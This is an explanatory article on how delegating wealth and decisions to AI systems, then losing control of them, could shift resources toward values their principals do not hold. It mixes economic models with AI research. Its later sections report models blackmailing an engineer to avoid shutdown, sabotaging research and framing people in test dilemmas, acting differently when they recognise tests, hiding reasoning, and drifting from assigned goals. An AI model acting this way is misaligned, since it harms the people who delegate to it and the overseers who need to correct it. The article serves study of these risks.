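# Value drift under uncontrolled AI: how losing control of AI could shift wealth and values away from the people who delegate to it

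## What "losing control" and "value drift" mean

Value drift is a change over time in the values that the world's resources serve. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the term refers to a worry about delegation. People hand work, money and decisions to AI systems because the systems are fast, cheap or good at the job. If people later cannot correct those systems, the wealth and influence they handed over may end up serving purposes other than their own. This could happen without a war or a sudden seizure of power, and they might even grow richer in the process.

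Value drift through delegation is much older than computing. In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano observed that owners who expect to die must find managers to carry on, but managers who share their values exactly are hard to find, so with each generation slightly different values come to direct the same wealth. Advanced AI raises the stakes because people could delegate far more of the world's business to it and might find it harder to take back control.

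### From delegation to drift

In this argument, stakeholders are the people whose resources and values are at issue before they delegate to AI. A principal hands over a task or asset, and a delegate is the person, firm or AI system that acts for the principal. People lose control of AI when they can no longer correct, redirect or stop the systems they depend on.

The claim is that stakeholders delegate to AI and lose control of it, the resources it manages then come to serve other values, and the world moves away from what the stakeholders wanted. For example, a pension fund might let an AI system choose its investments. At first the trustees read its reports and sometimes overrule it. Some years later, nobody on the staff can follow its reasoning, and switching it off would cost the fund more than the trustees are willing to lose. The trustees have then lost control, but the money may still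 serve only the pensioners.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist on this sort of separation in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They trace a path in which people transfer important authority to AI, human agency erodes, people lose any realistic way to restore it, and their disempowerment becomes permanent. They hold that each step needs its own empirical or theoretical argument. Delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, because people may keep their decision rights, their option to replace the delegate, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

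The value-drift chain can break in similar places. Trustees who maintain a working alternative can delegate for decades and keep control. An AI manager that nobody can dismiss may still invest in the members' interests. And if the money comes to serve different values, the members might welcome the change. A change of values is endorsed if the person would approve of it after informed reflection, as when members think the matter through and decide to stop backing coal companies. How strongly losing control tends to cause drift, and whether values would change just as much without AI, are both disputed.

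### What counts as losing control

Governments and researchers disagree about how serious and how lasting a loss of control must be to count as one. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found no common one. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, reserves the term for AI that operates outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes cases where control could be regained. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is much broader and includes an AI system that works beyond the scope its operators intended, which, read literally, covers a coding assistant that edits a file its user told it to leave alone.

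Stix and colleagues sort loss-of-control events by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Persistence matters most for value drift, since resources usually change their use gradually. A pension fund that loses control of its AI manager may lose very little in a week but almost everything over thirty years. Stix and colleagues reserve their strictest category for harm that is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction, and they leave human disempowerment out of the study as too uncertain. A slow and comfortable loss of influence therefore has no obvious place on their scale.

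Some definitions count delegation as part of the loss. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes loss of human agency as people delegating key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that diminish human control, which could leave people unable to shape a fulfilling life. That wording suits a survey of harms, but it blurs the step from delegation to loss of control, which Sienicki and Sienicki want argued separately.

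Controlling one's AI systems is also much narrower than controlling the future, which humanity may never have done. On the Effective Altruism Forum, AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel pointed out that nobody decided that farming would displace hunting and gathering, or that slavery would become common. He argues that no generation really chooses the future while competition is strong. He prefers more specific worries, for example that even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives, or that humanity might miss a rare chance to coordinate. In the world of the film *The Matrix*, he notes, people may have about as much say over the long run as hunter-gatherers did, but far less over their own lives. The narrower definition of control avoids his objection, because the trustees' ability to dismiss their AI manager doesn't depend on whether anyone controls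 the course of history.

### Which values control which resources

Christiano tracks value drift by asking which values control which resources, rather than who owns what. He treats people and organisations as "soups of potentially conflicting values", and says a value controls a resource if someone is applying the resource in its service. "Values" here include both grand moral theories and one individual's self-interest. If a woman spends nine tenths of her income on her family and gives the rest to a wildlife charity, her spending counts towards two values. A value's resource share is the fraction of all wealth and other means of influence applied in its service.

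Suppose the world holds 100 units of resources. Sixty serve value A, such as the comfort of a group of families, and forty serve value B, such as the protection of wild places. Both groups delegate the management of their resources to AI. Some years later, 50 units serve A, 30 serve B, and 20 serve C, a purpose that neither group holds, such as building ever more data centres for their own sake. The mix of values that the resources serve has drifted, even though the families and conservationists still care about exactly what they cared about before.

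One can put a number on it by adding up the changes in share, ignoring their signs, and halving the total:

drift = ½ × (|50 − 60| + |30 − 40| + |20 − 0|) = 20 units, or 20% of everything.

That is the amount that would have to move back to restore the original mix. The figure is crude because a unit lost to a purpose the families half like counts the same as a unit lost to one they detest.

The new numbers could have come about in three ways. First, shares could shift between holders whose values stay fixed. For example, the firm that runs the AI managers may have wanted C all along and invested its fees in data centres. Second, people could change their own values, with some of the families and conservationists coming to favour C, perhaps after years of advice from AI. Third, the AI managers' goals could change, so that they stop investing for A and B and instead pursue C with money that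 still formally belongs to their principals.

| What drifted | Ownership records show | Resources serve (A, B, C) | Stakeholders changed their minds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares between holders with fixed values | Families 50, conservationists 30, AI firm 20 | 50, 30, 20 | No |
| People's own values | Families 60, conservationists 40 | 50, 30, 20 | Yes, some of them |
| The delegates' goals | Families 60, conservationists 40 | 50, 30, 20 | No |

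Ownership records would show only the case in which the firm took its fees. This is the best reason for counting resources by the values they serve, but doing so is harder, because no record of those values exists and someone has to judge what a resource is really for.

Even for one person making one decision, it can be hard to tell whether her values have changed or an AI acting for her has failed to represent them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with the AI assistant Claude, gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might press her, without her noticing, into the view that economic needs should override nature, which would change her value judgement. Or she might still want to protect the forest but, short of time, ask the assistant to draft her public comment and send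 a text that does not reflect her position. She might also wrongly believe that the forest is degraded scrubland and vote to clear it. Her values would then be unchanged, and whether her vote was "in the service of" them would depend on whether one looks at her intention or at the result.

Something like a change in a delegate's goals already happens on a small scale. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports tests in which three AI models wrote software under fixed constraints. The models tended to break the constraints more often as a session went on, and they gave up constraints that conflicted with security or privacy more readily than they gave up security or privacy. These were programming tasks with little at stake, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how large the effect would be in an economy.

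*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) uses "value drift" even more narrowly, to mean the shift between the values a simulated character expresses in its first two conversations and those it expresses over its whole history. By the study's stricter measure, between 1.9% and 6.4% of characters drifted, depending on the model. This definition does not involve resources, and the study does not claim that its simulations match how human values change over time.

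### Control and alignment

Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) defines an aligned AI as one that tries to do what its principal, the person it works for, wants. This definition concerns only the AI's motive. An assistant who buys apples because he believes his employer likes them, when she in fact prefers oranges, has made a mistake but is still aligned. More knowledge would make him a better assistant without making him more aligned. Christiano concedes that the definition is very imprecise, and that "what H wants", where H is the principal, is even harder to pin down than "trying".

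Control concerns what the principal can do, so control and alignment can exist without each other. A firm can keep control of an AI system it distrusts by locking it inside a secure computer. Christiano doesn't count such precautions as alignment because they cope with a difference in preferences instead of avoiding it. Conversely, a loyal manager whom nobody can dismiss is aligned but not under control.

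That loyal manager could in principle hold the mix at 60 and 40 for ever, but it may misjudge what its principals want, and with control gone nobody can correct the mistake. It may also try to build an aligned successor but produce an unaligned one, a possibility that Christiano expressly allows. Or it may follow its principals faithfully while their values change. *What's your p weird*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a future in which AI does what people want, nobody loses power, and new technology lets people re-engineer their own desires. A majority endorses each step on reflection, but the final values are ones that the people at the beginning would reject outright. The post's author puts the chance of this at roughly 50%, which is a personal guess. One commenter replied that a capable aligned system would see the problem and not simply follow people's wishes of the moment.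 Still, the scenario shows that endorsement of each change does not guarantee that the original stakeholders would accept the result.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) defines "alignment" as the degree to which any system, including an economy or a state, satisfies what humans want. In these terms, every AI system might do as its owner wishes while the economy as a whole serves people worse and worse.

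### Wealth, share and power

If the economy in the example triples from 100 units to 300 while the mix drifts to 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the families' value commands 150 units instead of 60, the conservationists' 90 instead of 40, and C 60 instead of none. The families and conservationists are both more than twice as rich, but both have lost influence relative to C. Kulveit and colleagues call this pattern relative disempowerment, in which people keep or increase their wealth while their share of economic influence falls. They find a parallel in the cultures of many Indigenous peoples in North America, which by some measures are more vibrant than ever, with new tools for making and spreading traditional art, but remain marginal within modern states. In the harsher case, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy.

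Relative loss can turn into absolute loss wherever supply is fixed. If there are 100 plots of land and everyone spends the same fraction of their wealth on land, the conservationists go from 40 plots to 30, even though they have more than twice the money. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to outbid people for land, energy and raw materials.

A quick argument for pessimism is that AI will gain power, that one party's gain in power is another's loss, and that people will therefore lose power. Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, shows that this argument conflates two meanings of "power". "Power over" someone is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not, while "power to" is the capacity to do a broad range of things. Illegitimate power over someone leaves them worse off by definition, but one party can gain "power to" without another losing it.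 A researcher who cures cancer and grows rich gains power to do many things, and so do the patients. AI systems are usually expected to seek power because money and technology help with almost any goal. That is a reason to expect them to seek "power to", so it does not follow, without further steps, that people will lose power.

Having power over people doesn't always disempower them either. A good basketball coach, for example, directs the players with their consent and for their benefit. Bales therefore separates three harms: domination, which is being subject to illegitimate power; incapacitation, which is losing the capacity to build a flourishing life; and disenfranchisement, which is humanity losing its influence over the shape of civilisation.

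Bales argues that AI systems would probably seek power over people only if their abilities fell in a middle range, strong enough to dominate people but not so strong that they had no use for human labour and nothing to fear from human resistance. The argument that they would seek power is also simplest if force serves them better than trade. Bales doubts that it always would, since war is costly and people could retaliate with AI systems of their own. AI systems could also harm people without controlling them, by taking the resources they need. That becomes likely if some systems have goals so large and long-term that more resources always help, but Bales considers the existing arguments for such extreme assumptions speculative and the question unsettled. He also covers only AI systems that actively seize power, whereas value drift can reduce people's share without any seizure.

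One of his scenarios sharply separates people's wealth from their share of all resources. People keep most of Earth's resources and a flourishing society, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. Nobody on Earth needs to be poor or oppressed, but humanity has a say in almost nothing that happens.

Whether the people on Earth have lost anything important depends on what they want. Good health, a decent home and safe children take a finite amount of resources, so someone who wants only these is not harmed if their share falls from 60% to 1%, as long as the 1% pays for them and nobody can take it away. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible loses almost everything if their share falls that far. Bales describes the underlying issue as how far morality is insatiable, meaning that it demands vast resources whenever they are available. Kulveit and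 colleagues regard even the outcome where people still live comfortably as an enormous loss of human potential. Most people probably have both kinds of wants, and Christiano's tally counts such a person twice, once for their household and once for the cause they support.

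## When shares of wealth hold steady and when they move

People who want to shape the far future, as well as live comfortably now, need a lasting share of the world's resources. Christiano opens his 2014 essay on capital with a model, which he calls naive, where shares can last forever. In this model, tomorrow's resources come mostly from today's, and whoever controls today's resources also controls what they produce. If everyone reinvests everything, total resources grow and everyone's share stays the same. For example, if farmers own only seed corn, one who holds 1% of the corn and plants it all will hold 1% of the next harvest, provided that the others plant all of theirs and the fields are equally good.

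Farmers who eat some of their corn lose some of their share of the wealth to those who plant more. Eventually the most patient farmers hold nearly all the corn, and the shares stop changing. So even the naive model allows value drift, but only towards values that put the future ahead of the present.

### Why fortunes have not lasted, and why they might

The distribution of wealth a thousand years ago seems to have had little predictable effect on the world today, and long-term investors don't dominate the economy, although the model implies they should. Christiano thinks the main reason is that people are the world's most important resource, and owning a lot now doesn't give anyone control over the people who will be alive later. He draws four consequences from this and argues that AI could undo each of them.

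Parents and teachers pass on their values unreliably, and people change their minds during their lives, so a value held by 1% of this generation may not be held by 1% of the next. Owners of AI systems could probably eventually learn to set the systems' values directly, so if 1% of the world's AI systems served a value, 1% of the new ones could serve it too.

Wages also reduce the influence of people who live off capital. Owners of capital earn only about 30% of the world's income, so someone with 1% of all capital receives about 0.3% of that income. Their influence shrinks unless they also earn about 1% of all wages. But if cheap machine intelligence pushes human wages below subsistence, as Christiano expects, someone who owns 1% of the world's resources will own about 1% of its machine workers and receive 1% of the income from labour as well.

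Governments tax and confiscate large fortunes. Christiano answers that AI systems may win political representation, since they could argue as persuasively as people and seem as sympathetic. If 1% of them shared an owner's values, he sees no particular reason for politics to make those values less common. This looks like the weakest of his four arguments, because the other 99% can vote to tax that 1%, whether the voters are people or AIs.

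Finally, owners die, and their successors never share their values exactly. An AI manager might share an owner's values exactly, and it or its copies could manage the money indefinitely.

In Christiano's view, accidents need not change anyone's share of wealth. If the world grows by 2% a year and chance destroys 1%, net growth is 1% and shares stay the same. If one owner's loss is another's windfall, then being in a position to receive windfalls is a kind of asset, and an owner with 5% of everything can hold 5% of that asset too.

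Christiano concludes that AI may bring a "crystallization of influence", in which the distribution of resources soon after human-level AI arrives lasts for a very long time. He finds this plausible but very far from certain, and much depends on whether owners can set the values of their AI systems and keep those values from changing. Death, wages and taxes have worn down large fortunes regardless of what their owners wanted. Without these pressures, a fortune that had passed to an AI with its own aims would last as well as one held by a human. Christiano considers it perhaps most troubling that influence might shift to "machines with alien values" during the transition.

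The transition could also move shares between people all at once. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households that expect AI to replace all human labour at some unknown date. When that happens, each household receives a portion of the AI workforce in proportion to its wealth raised to a power, λ. If two households have 60 and 40 units of wealth, they receive equal portions when λ is 0. When λ is 1, they receive 60% and 40%, which preserves their old shares. When λ is 2, the ratio is 3,600 to 1,600, so they receive 69% and 31%. Maresca uses 1 as the baseline but sees good reason to think the true value may be much higher.

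Households in the model know all this in advance, so each one saves more to get ahead. One-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the contest. Because all households save more, none gains on the others, and they all consume less in the meantime. Maresca concedes that the average household probably doesn't hold such beliefs about AI. In that case, the few that do could pull ahead, since the rest would not be saving more to compete.

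### Copying the AI's strategy

Suppose that an unaligned AI, one pursuing aims that no person gave it, controls 1% of the world's resources, while people with aligned AI systems control the other 99%. Whether the 1% grows depends on whether the AI can do something that the people can't. Christiano later named the hopeful answer, that it can't, the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-run influence, a group of people with the same resources could follow an equivalent strategy and gain about as much. The people would gain flexible influence, such as money, which they can decide how to use later. They need this flexibility because they don't yet know what they will want in the long run, whereas the AI may have had a fixed goal from the start.

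The mathematical basis is a theorem in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, which considers a game in which players divide a fixed prize. Each player chooses an action, and the split depends on everyone's actions and on some unknown fact about the world. Shares are never negative and always add up to 1. The game is symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they swap shares. Taylor proves that, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the prize whatever the unknown fact turns out to be, provided that it knows the other side's strategy.

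For the proof, let k be 100, and let the AI be a coalition with 1% of the players. The other 99% divide into 99 groups, each as large as the AI's coalition. Each group independently chooses its actions at random, with the same probabilities as the AI uses. All 100 groups, including the AI, are then in the same position, so they must expect equal shares. Because the shares add up to 1, each group expects 1%, and the people's 99 groups together expect 99%. The groups don't need to share a secret plan, and each needs only as much internal coordination as the AI has. This matters because a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

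The guarantee rises in steps. A coalition of 99% can secure 99%, but a coalition of 60% can be sure of only half. One reader of Taylor's post showed that no stronger guarantee was possible, because in some games a coalition just short of two thirds can't get more than half. Minorities have no useful guarantee. In one of Taylor's games, the players who choose the most popular action split the prize equally. If there are 1,000 actions, a coalition with 51% of the players can agree on one at random and expect at least 99.9% of the prize. The argument therefore protects people only while they hold most of the resources, and if an AI's share passed half, the same mathematics could work against them.

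Taylor also points out that copying is harder in real life than in the game. The best way to gain resources depends on one's position. For example, a firm can't copy a rival's plan to mine land the rival already owns. People would have to work out the equivalent plan for their own position, and Taylor leaves open how they could do that.

Christiano treats the assumption only as a crude approximation. He argues that good plans for long-run impact usually translate into plans for gaining flexible influence. An AI that wants to cover the planet with data centres would first need money, computers and energy, and so would people who have yet to decide what they want. People who start with 99% might even end up with more by joining forces to shut the unaligned AI down. He also says they must have aligned AI of their own, since otherwise the unaligned AI would think better than they could and they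 couldn't copy its thinking. The assumption can fail in many other ways, for example because people need food and clean air and machines don't.

### How fast a small share can grow

If both sides can copy each other's strategies, their holdings grow at the same rate. If the rates differ, the ratio between the two holdings changes exponentially:

ratio after t years = starting ratio × exp((g1 − g2) × t)

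Here g1 and g2 are the yearly growth rates of the two holdings, with continuous compounding. Suppose people start with 99% of the wealth and the AI with 1%, and people's wealth grows by 3% a year and the AI's by 4%. The ratio of people's wealth to the AI's starts at 99 and is multiplied by exp(−0.01) each year. The two holdings are equal when 0.01 × t, with t in years, reaches the natural logarithm of 99, which is about 4.6, so this takes about 460 years.

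| AI's lead in growth rate | Years until the AI holds half | Years until it holds 99% | AI's share after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 460 | 919 | 1.3% |
| 5 percentage points | 92 | 184 | 4.3% |
| 20 percentage points | 23 | 46 | 80% |

With a lead of 5 points, people would still hold nearly 96% after a generation and might see little to worry about, but with a lead of 20 points they would lose most of their share over the same period.

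Christiano accepts that those who care less about the long run will have less influence over it, which may favour an unaligned AI. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that the AI spends all of its 1% of wealth on gaining long-run influence, while people spend a tenth of their 99% on it. The AI then holds 1 of the 10.9 units devoted to long-run influence, or about 9%. Christiano treats this kind of advantage as a one-time gain. Once people have set aside their 9.9 units, they can copy whatever the AI does with its 1 unit, so the shares need not move again.

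The result is much worse for people if they make the same choice every year. Suppose both sides earn 5% a year on their wealth, and the AI reinvests all its earnings while people reinvest a tenth of theirs. The AI's holdings then grow by 5% a year and people's by 0.5%, and the two are equal after about 102 years. With AI systems like this, it matters a great deal whether people build a fund and leave it to grow or keep living off most of the income.

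### Saving and returns when machines do the work

The strategy-stealing argument concerns a contest between people and an AI, but the same arithmetic applies to contests among people. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow over generations, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. In December 2025 the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

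In the past, they argue, capital accumulation corrected itself. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated capital, each unit of it earned less and workers' wages rose. Capital's share of income in developed countries has stayed between 20% and 40%. If robots can do all the work, labor is no longer scarce. Owners can keep adding robots without making the earlier ones much less useful, and capital's share of income rises towards 100%.

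Trammell and Patel then consider a world in which everyone faces the same tax rate, suffers no sudden losses, saves the same fraction of their income and earns the same returns. Inequality would freeze, as in Christiano's naive model, but at an extreme level. They suggest that the Gini coefficient for income, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same income to 1 when one person has it all, might settle at about 0.95. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They start from a very unequal distribution of company shares, in which the richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded stock and the poorest half own 1%.

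They doubt that shares of wealth would stay frozen, because people would still save different amounts and earn different returns. Those who save more will pull further ahead each year, and large investors will probably keep getting into deals that small ones can't. The portion of American corporate capital in private firms, which the public mostly cannot invest in, rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% by the time they wrote. They concede that AI might narrow the gap between large and small investors by helping small savers pool their money or judge what a private firm is worth.

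When returns are high, small differences in how much owners reinvest shift shares of wealth faster. An owner's wealth grows each year by roughly the rate of return multiplied by the fraction of that return they reinvest. If one owner reinvests everything and another reinvests 80%, their growth rates differ by 1 percentage point when both earn 5% a year. The difference is 20 points when both earn 100%, a rate that Trammell and Patel use to illustrate an economy of self-replicating robot factories. If the owner who reinvests everything starts with 1% of their combined wealth, that owner catches up in about 460 years at the lower return and 23 years at the higher one.

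Attitudes to risk have a similar effect. Trammell and Patel report that, when everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who invest approximately according to the Kelly rule end up owning almost everything. The rule maximises the expected logarithm of an investor's wealth. For a gambler who can bet repeatedly at even odds and wins 60% of the time, the rule is to stake 20% of her wealth on each bet, and in the long run her wealth then grows by about 2% a bet. If she stakes only 5%, it grows by about 0.9% a bet, and if she stakes half, it shrinks by about 3.4%. A parent who wants above all to be sure of paying for her children's home may sensibly invest more cautiously than the rule recommends, but an AI that cares only about its long-run share has no such reason for caution.

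Trammell and Patel therefore expect the future to belong to those who start rich, save patiently, take roughly the right risks and can bind themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. In an automated economy, a family that squandered its capital could hardly recover, because its members' wages would be too low to rebuild it. They expect more people to put their money into trusts that forbid heirs to spend it quickly, and they note that an AI agent may be easier to commit to a policy than a person is.

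### Would wages really disappear?

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that AI may raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share will reach 100%. People add to the stock of machines only while the return covers depreciation plus whatever reward they want for waiting. For capital's share to reach 100%, the return must stay above that threshold forever, however many machines there are. Otherwise the share might climb to 70% or 80% and stop there. Rapid progress raises the threshold because it makes last year's machines obsolete. If a machine loses 30% of its value in a year and savers want 3% for waiting, it must earn 33%.

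Trammell and Patel had already noted that their conclusion holds only if capital can grow on its own after depreciation. They also cited an estimate that graphics chips lose 30% of their value a year. Their January 2026 additions to the essay cover consumption taxes and what they mean by full automation, but do not address Albrecht's point about obsolescence.

*Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), a later essay by Trammell for the research organisation Forethought, uses a simple model in which a robot that does nothing else can build A robots a year. On Albrecht's figures, A must be at least about a third, so a robot must be able to copy itself within about three years. That is plausible for a highly automated factory, but keeping it up for ever is much harder, because land, energy or ore may run short.

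Albrecht's objection weakens the forecast about labour more than the forecast about owners. If capital took 75% of income and wages the rest, someone with 1% of all capital would earn 0.75% of total income, far more than Christiano's 0.3%, though wages would still dilute the fortune a little. Albrecht also assumes that all savers are equally impatient. If some will save for a 2% annual return while others want 5%, the patient ones will keep buying capital after the others have begun to spend, and ownership will keep shifting even if the total stock of capital has stopped growing.

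Wages might also survive because people want some things from other people. Trammell shows how strong this effect could be with a formula for a consumer's satisfaction, 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)), where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human work she consumes. Machine goods can give her at most ten points and human work at most one, but after ten units of machine goods she gains almost nothing from more. If everyone consumes ten units of K and one of L, nearly 99% of spending goes on human work.

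Trammell still expects labour's share to fall towards zero. Beautiful beaches and historic objects will also stay scarce, so they will compete for the same spending. The value of armies and lawyers depends on how they compare with those of rivals, so nations and firms may never feel that they have enough. Going to a human concert also means giving up an evening of machine entertainment that might be far better. Some goals have no limit. A philanthropist who values each additional happy artificial mind as much as the last would always have a use for more capital, and Trammell argues that in principle one such person could drive capital's share to 100%. An AI with an open-ended goal would have the same effect, so even one small holder of capital with such a goal could in time redirect most of the economy.

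In his interview *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* (2026), Patel adds that only people want a human barista, and that their money flows out to the machine economy whenever they buy automated goods, while machines trading with each other don't need to hire people. Alex Imas, who heads AGI economics at Google DeepMind, replies that economists have a terrible record of forecasting such things. David Ricardo, writing during the Industrial Revolution, correctly predicted that machines would take over the jobs he knew, but he missed the new service jobs that people would create.

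Labour's share of income today gives little guidance on whether it would level off, as Albrecht suggests, or go to zero. Krugman (2026) writes in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* that American workers' share of national income was falling rapidly even before the AI boom. He expects it to fall faster now that investment is moving into data centres, which employ very few people. Imas points to research that finds no long-run fall once economists hold the accounting methods constant. Even if Krugman is right, a decline that began before AI doesn't show where the share would end up.

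### Taxing the growing share

Trammell and Patel think a global, steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. By the share formula, to stop one holding from gaining on another, a yearly tax on the faster-growing one must equal the difference between their growth rates. That is about 1% of its value if it grows 1 percentage point a year faster, and about 20% if it grows 20 points faster.

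They acknowledge that a tax that discourages saving would slow growth more in an automated economy than it does today, because saving would drive growth. Capital can also leave. If two countries hold equal amounts of capital and investors direct all new investment to the one with lower taxes, that country has twice as much as the other after about ten years at a 5% return, and after one year at 100%. Taxing land and other natural resources avoids both problems, but those resources earn only about 5% of world income, too little for such a tax to hold down inequality by itself.

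Albrecht objects that workers would pay for such a tax while wages still matter. If savers insist on 4% after tax, a 20% tax on their earnings means firms must offer 5% to attract them. Firms then use less capital, so workers produce and earn less. An international agreement would not solve this, because savers can escape the tax by consuming instead of investing.

How governments spend the money also matters. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that a capital tax lowers income inequality in the short run if governments distribute the proceeds equally to everyone. The effect is smaller if they subsidise labour, and it reverses if they subsidise AI. Albrecht's warning therefore applies most to the transition years and to workers who receive little back. Once machines do nearly all the work, there are few wages left to lower, and the main drawback is slower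 growth.

Several economists preferred a flat tax on consumption, which doesn't penalise saving. Trammell and Patel replied in January 2026 that such a tax, with the revenue returned in equal sums, can be efficient, but that capital still eventually becomes completely concentrated if large investors earn higher returns. Whether that matters depends on why someone objects to inequality. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Dos Capital* that he would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth while other people own galaxies, so long as he could enjoy it in peace. But he takes seriously the worry that great wealth becomes political power.

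Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that Trammell and Patel assume people will keep owning the capital. He grants that their conclusions follow if people do, if they keep control of their investments, and if governments respect property claims indefinitely. But AI systems that pursue returns directly would earn the best returns, so he expects them to end up with nearly everything if they can own property. Jan Kulveit, commenting on the original essay, likewise expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero, because new kinds of asset will appear quickly and AI systems will understand them better than their human owners do. In that case, even the most patient family would lose its share of wealth unless the AI systems investing for it kept its aims.

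## How the goals of AI agents change when nobody corrects them

Today's AI systems stay close to their assigned aims partly because people keep correcting them. When someone notices a system doing the wrong thing, they look for the cause, then rewrite its instructions, retrain it, limit what it can do or replace it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company does this. Researchers write tests for known failures, such as misleading users or exceeding permissions, and run them on each new model. They also watch for misbehaviour during reinforcement learning, when a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks, and use what they see to decide whether to continue or change the training.

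Suppose that each year an AI manager diverts 2% of the money still serving its principal. After 30 years without correction, 45% of the money serves other purposes. If a yearly review finds half of the misdirected money and returns it, the misdirected share never exceeds 4%. If the review finds only a tenth, that share levels off at about 17%. This calculation assumes that the errors all lean the same way; errors in random directions would partly cancel out.

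People can't correct changes in an AI agent's goals that they don't notice, and these changes may become harder to notice. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that they can't test a model in every situation it might meet, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Newer models may also recognise tests that earlier models took to be real. Reading a model's written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Trustees could therefore keep the formal right to dismiss an AI manager long after losing the ability to tell when they should.

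### Learning a goal imperfectly

Developers can't write a goal directly into a language model. They train it on a large amount of text, then on examples and rewards, and hope that it applies what it learned to situations the training didn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which this failed. In fictional workplace dilemmas, several companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

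Kutasov and colleagues considered two explanations for such behaviour, and attributed it mainly to a gap in Claude's safety training rather than to training that had rewarded it by accident. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, whereas in the dilemmas the model acted on its own and used tools such as email. They think that in these unfamiliar situations it fell back on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

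They then compared ways of closing the gap, using the average rate of misbehaviour across three kinds of dilemma: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Text used, in tokens (short pieces of words) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | 29 million | 3% |
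| More examples with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last kind of training looked least like the test, since a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The model trained this way also did best overall on a separate, broader audit. Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test lowered the test score but did not improve the audit results. Training a model against the exact failure someone has spotted may therefore remove the warning sign and leave most of the problem in place.

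Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs. This cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, though that training rewarded harmless behaviour. They don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating, and they worked mainly with Anthropic's small and mid-sized models.

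Lindsey is less optimistic, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues found methods that worked on a few difficult tests, while Lindsey was describing alignment training more broadly. A principal who delegates to an AI for thirty years needs its goals to hold in situations nobody has thought to test.

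An imperfectly learned goal may still be a decent one. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considers most current models "pretty well aligned". He would find it hard to choose whether to trust what Claude 3 Opus, an older model, or a typical person would want after long reflection. He is still very worried about later models.

### Drifting during long use

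A model that starts with the right goal can also stray from it during one long task. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) gave models the role of portfolio manager in a simulated investment firm. The opening instructions set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent then read news of more profitable rivals and emails from stakeholders who wanted better returns, but no message directly told it to change its goal.

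Arike and colleagues measured drift by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure:

drift = share of budget invested according to the goal without pressure − the same share under pressure

If an agent put 80% of its budget into low-emission companies when left alone and 60% under pressure, its drift was 0.2. The experiment covered four models from 2024, with 20 runs for each setting. When the instructions only stated the goal, average drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit while the messages favoured lower emissions. The coding agents described earlier were uneven in a similar way, giving up some constraints more readily than others.

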